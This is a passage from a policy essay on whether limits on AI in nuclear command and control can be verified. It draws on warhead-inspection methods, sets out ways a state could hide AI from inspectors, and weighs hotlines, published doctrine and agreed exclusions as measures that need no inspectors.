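Many people have the authority to look, but no public law seems to require any of them to establish whether AI takes part in attack assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring a yearly classified report that lists each AI tool in NC3, its approved function, the date of its last test and every incident. A senator's staff could compare one year's list with the next and would notice if a "maintenance" tool had started to rank warnings. This depends on the Pentagon reporting honestly, so the inspector general would have to check a few entries at random.

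### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

No foreign government has these powers over the Pentagon, and the Pentagon doesn't have them over Russian or Chinese command centres. In past nuclear arms control, each side could see much of what was being limited, because satellites photographed silos and submarines under construction and observed missile tests. Lin argues that AI work happens behind closed doors, and that even an inspector in the room can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that is running. A determined adversary could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

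A government needs months or years to build a silo but only minutes to copy a program, so an inspection is weak evidence of what software is running the next day. Inspection can also expose weaknesses. If a warning filter discards every heat source below a certain brightness, an adversary who reads the code learns how dim a missile has to be to go undetected. A state could therefore refuse inspection even if it had kept AI out.

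Some researchers are more optimistic about verifying AI agreements in general. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks enough preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some of which use external devices to monitor AI chips.

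But these proposals are mostly about AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, and a missile-warning classifier can be tiny. Suppose engineers train a network with 10,000 adjustable numbers on 100,000 tracks, going through the whole set 100 times. At roughly six operations per number per track on each pass, training takes 6 × 10^11 operations. An ordinary laptop can do that in a few seconds, so counting chips would never reveal it. The methods are more promising for a large language model that advises commanders, though a state could still run a trained model on a few machines.

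### How to check a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors have already worked on how to confirm something about an object they aren't allowed to see. If a country agrees to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that it isn't a dummy, while the host wants to keep the design secret. One solution is an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software that hides the detectors' detailed measurements and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail", as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains.

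The measurements can test for an attribute, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, but the choice of attributes may reveal a secret. The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a warhead already known to be real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests picking the template at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is very likely to be genuine, because a country that put dummies on its missiles would give up its own deterrent.

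The barrier then becomes the weak point. The host has to be sure that it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that it doesn't show "pass" for everything. Inspectors under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, had a much simpler task. They checked their neutron detectors mainly by seeing whether the devices responded to a test source. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the inspectors did little or no testing for tampering with the detectors' software.

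One way around this is never to record the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed such a method in 2014, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) builds on it. Detectors behind the object count the neutrons that pass through it. Suppose the template would add 3,000 counts to one detector and 4,500 to another. Before the test, the host secretly loads 7,000 counts into the first and 5,500 into the second. A genuine warhead then brings both to 10,000, give or take about 100 from random variation, and the inspectors learn only that it matches. A dummy that let 600 more neutrons through to one detector would stand out because that detector would read 10,600.

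The host could still cheat by loading a second set of detectors to suit a dummy, so the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the candidate. A cheating host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten rounds.

### What carries over to software

Some of this would work for a warning centre. The state could give inspectors the hash of its warning software, and a device that both sides had built and checked could later recompute it. The device would show only "match" or "no match", so the inspectors would learn nothing about the code. They could also choose at random which computers to check.

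But a match proves only that the software is the same as before. To know that the original contained no AI, someone would have to read it, which the state wants to avoid. Even then, the reader might not spot the AI. Engineers can train a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, and write out the result as ordinary rules, such as "reject the track if its speed is below 3.1 and its brightness below 0.4". The reader couldn't tell whether a programmer or a training program had chosen those numbers.

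Inspectors can verify a warhead partly by measuring it, because plutonium emits neutrons whatever its owner says, but a trained model has no comparable physical signature. The template method also depends on the deployed warhead being real, which a state has an interest in ensuring. A state has a similar interest in keeping its real warning software in its warning centre, but it can run a second program alongside that software, whereas a second warhead can't fit in the same place as the first.

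### "No AI takes part in our attack assessment"

Suppose a state makes this declaration and invites inspectors to its main warning centre. The inspectors would have an advantage over those looking for a secret laboratory, because a country has few warning centres and other governments usually know where they are. The table shows what the inspectors might be able to check.

| What inspectors could see | What it would prove | How the state could cheat |
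|---|---|---|
| Officers judging warnings at their screens | People take part | Run a model elsewhere that decides what appears on the screens |
| Cables and network equipment in the centre | Which connections enter the room | Process the data with AI at the satellite ground station |
| Source code, and its hash on the running computer | That code was on that computer that day | Write a trained model out as rules, or replace the code later |
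| The system's answers to the inspectors' own test data | How it behaves in the test | Switch to a simpler program during the visit |
| Logs of past alerts | What the logged system did | Leave the AI system out of the logs |

The cheat in the fourth row has a civilian precedent. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Regulators took years to find out, even though they could buy as many of the cars as they liked.

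Repeated visits help only if the state can't prepare for them. If each unannounced visit has a 30% chance of finding a hidden model, five visits have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). But if inspectors have to give an hour's notice and staff can remove the model in ten minutes, the chance is close to zero however many visits there are. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let a rival's officers into their warning centres unannounced.

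The inspectors could also accuse an honest state. Without an agreed definition of machine learning, they might apply the term to a routine that smooths radar data while the host calls it ordinary statistics, and both could be right.

A narrower declaration would be easier to check. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes that AI used for warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Inspectors could check that no cable connects the two, or look for a mechanical switch that needs two people, without reading any code. Pravda.Ru mentions similar proposals for one-way links and two-key systems. The state could still build a hidden second connection, but it would have to keep that secret from its own technicians.

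The same hardware can't block bad advice. Attack assessment requires data to flow from the sensors to the officers, and a data diode that allows this will pass on a model's mistaken conclusion as easily as a radar track. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of checking the narrow commitment that a machine can't launch weapons than the wider one that also covers informing the leader.

### Measures that need no inspectors

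Governments can reduce some of the danger without proving that AI is kept out of nuclear command. The easiest step is *published doctrine*. General Assembly resolution 80/23 "urges" nuclear-armed states that haven't yet done so to publish national policies affirming that people will control and oversee command systems that use AI, according to the text Kimball quotes. The resolution calls for openness and accepts that such systems may contain AI. A published policy shows only what a government says it intends, but other governments can notice when the wording changes.

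*Exchanged definitions* would deal with the problem that "nuclear command" covers much more in American usage than in Chinese. The United States and China could each fill in the same form, saying whether a trained model filters satellite data, merges sensor reports, estimates intent or recommends a response. They wouldn't have to reveal how any of it works, but the exchange wouldn't expose a false answer.

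A state could give a *demonstration of procedure* by inviting foreign officers to an exercise in which its crews receive a false alarm, switch off the AI and resolve the alarm by hand. The visitors would learn that the crews can do this, but not whether they would in a real crisis.

*Incident hotlines* have the best record. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. According to War on the Rocks, it led to Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, whose role expanded in 2013 to include cyber crises. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is working on a sturdier global system called CATALINK. In *Two Black Boxes*, the institute's nuclear policy associate, Murphy (2026), argues that AI developers and nuclear officials should learn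 more about each other's fields. This would also help with hotlines, because a duty officer has to recognise an AI incident to report it, and the officer who takes the call has to decide whether the explanation is true.

*Agreed exclusions* rule out particular uses. Kimball would exclude AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, both in advance and during a war. This exclusion is clearly defined, but it may be even harder to check than one covering attack assessment, because planning takes place in offices on ordinary computers. Excluding AI from the launch stage would be a better start, because there is hardware to inspect.

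All of these measures are voluntary, and states can abandon them. Russia announced in 2023, after invading Ukraine, that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

Little of this has yet happened among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In early 2025 their official dialogue on reducing nuclear risks did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, now reports that the five are holding closed consultations that do cover AI. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks.

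The most systematic search for workable measures is a project described on the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page. The network is running it with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners consider a "human in the loop" necessary but not enough to prevent every kind of accident. They plan to list specific safeguards, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the safeguards would work there. That order makes sense because a safeguard built around an American president's sole authority might not suit Pakistan's command body.

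In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, ran two features on the same problem, *AI and Nuclear Command* and *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*. The first argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

### Are promises worth having if nobody can check them?

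In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's 2024 promise on human control "a valuable first step" but add that much work remains. One reason to agree is that a state has its own motives for keeping such a promise, since a machine that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack first endangers the country that owns it. Shared expectations also make it easier to notice when a rival departs from them, which can give early warning.

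Lin draws the line according to who bears the risk. A state that uses AI carelessly in its own command system is well placed to fix the problem itself, but one that uses AI to find an enemy's submarines gains an advantage while putting the enemy at risk. He therefore advises states not to rely on mutual promises to give up AI that could help with a first strike, since each side would be tempted to cheat and neither could detect the other's cheating.

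The case against unverifiable promises is that people may believe them. A president who trusts that a rival's officers check every warning might think it safe to move bombers closer to the border in a crisis. Moving them could be a fatal mistake if a model is actually reading the radar and nobody questions its output. Legislators may also accept a promise instead of asking how the warning centre works. And a leader could falsely deny having an automatic launch system as easily as falsely claim to have one.

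A promise is weak evidence if states that meant to break it would be almost as likely to make it as states that meant to keep it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival keeps AI out of attack assessment. If 95% of states that keep it out would declare so, and 80% of states that don't would make the same declaration, the declaration raises the analyst's estimate only to 54%. Inspections can be stronger evidence. Suppose 60% of states that keep their warning and launch systems separate would let inspectors examine the wiring between them, but only 10% of other states would. If the rival allows the inspection, an analyst who started at 50% should now think there is an 86% chance that the two systems are separate, but would still know almost nothing about what the officers see on their screens.
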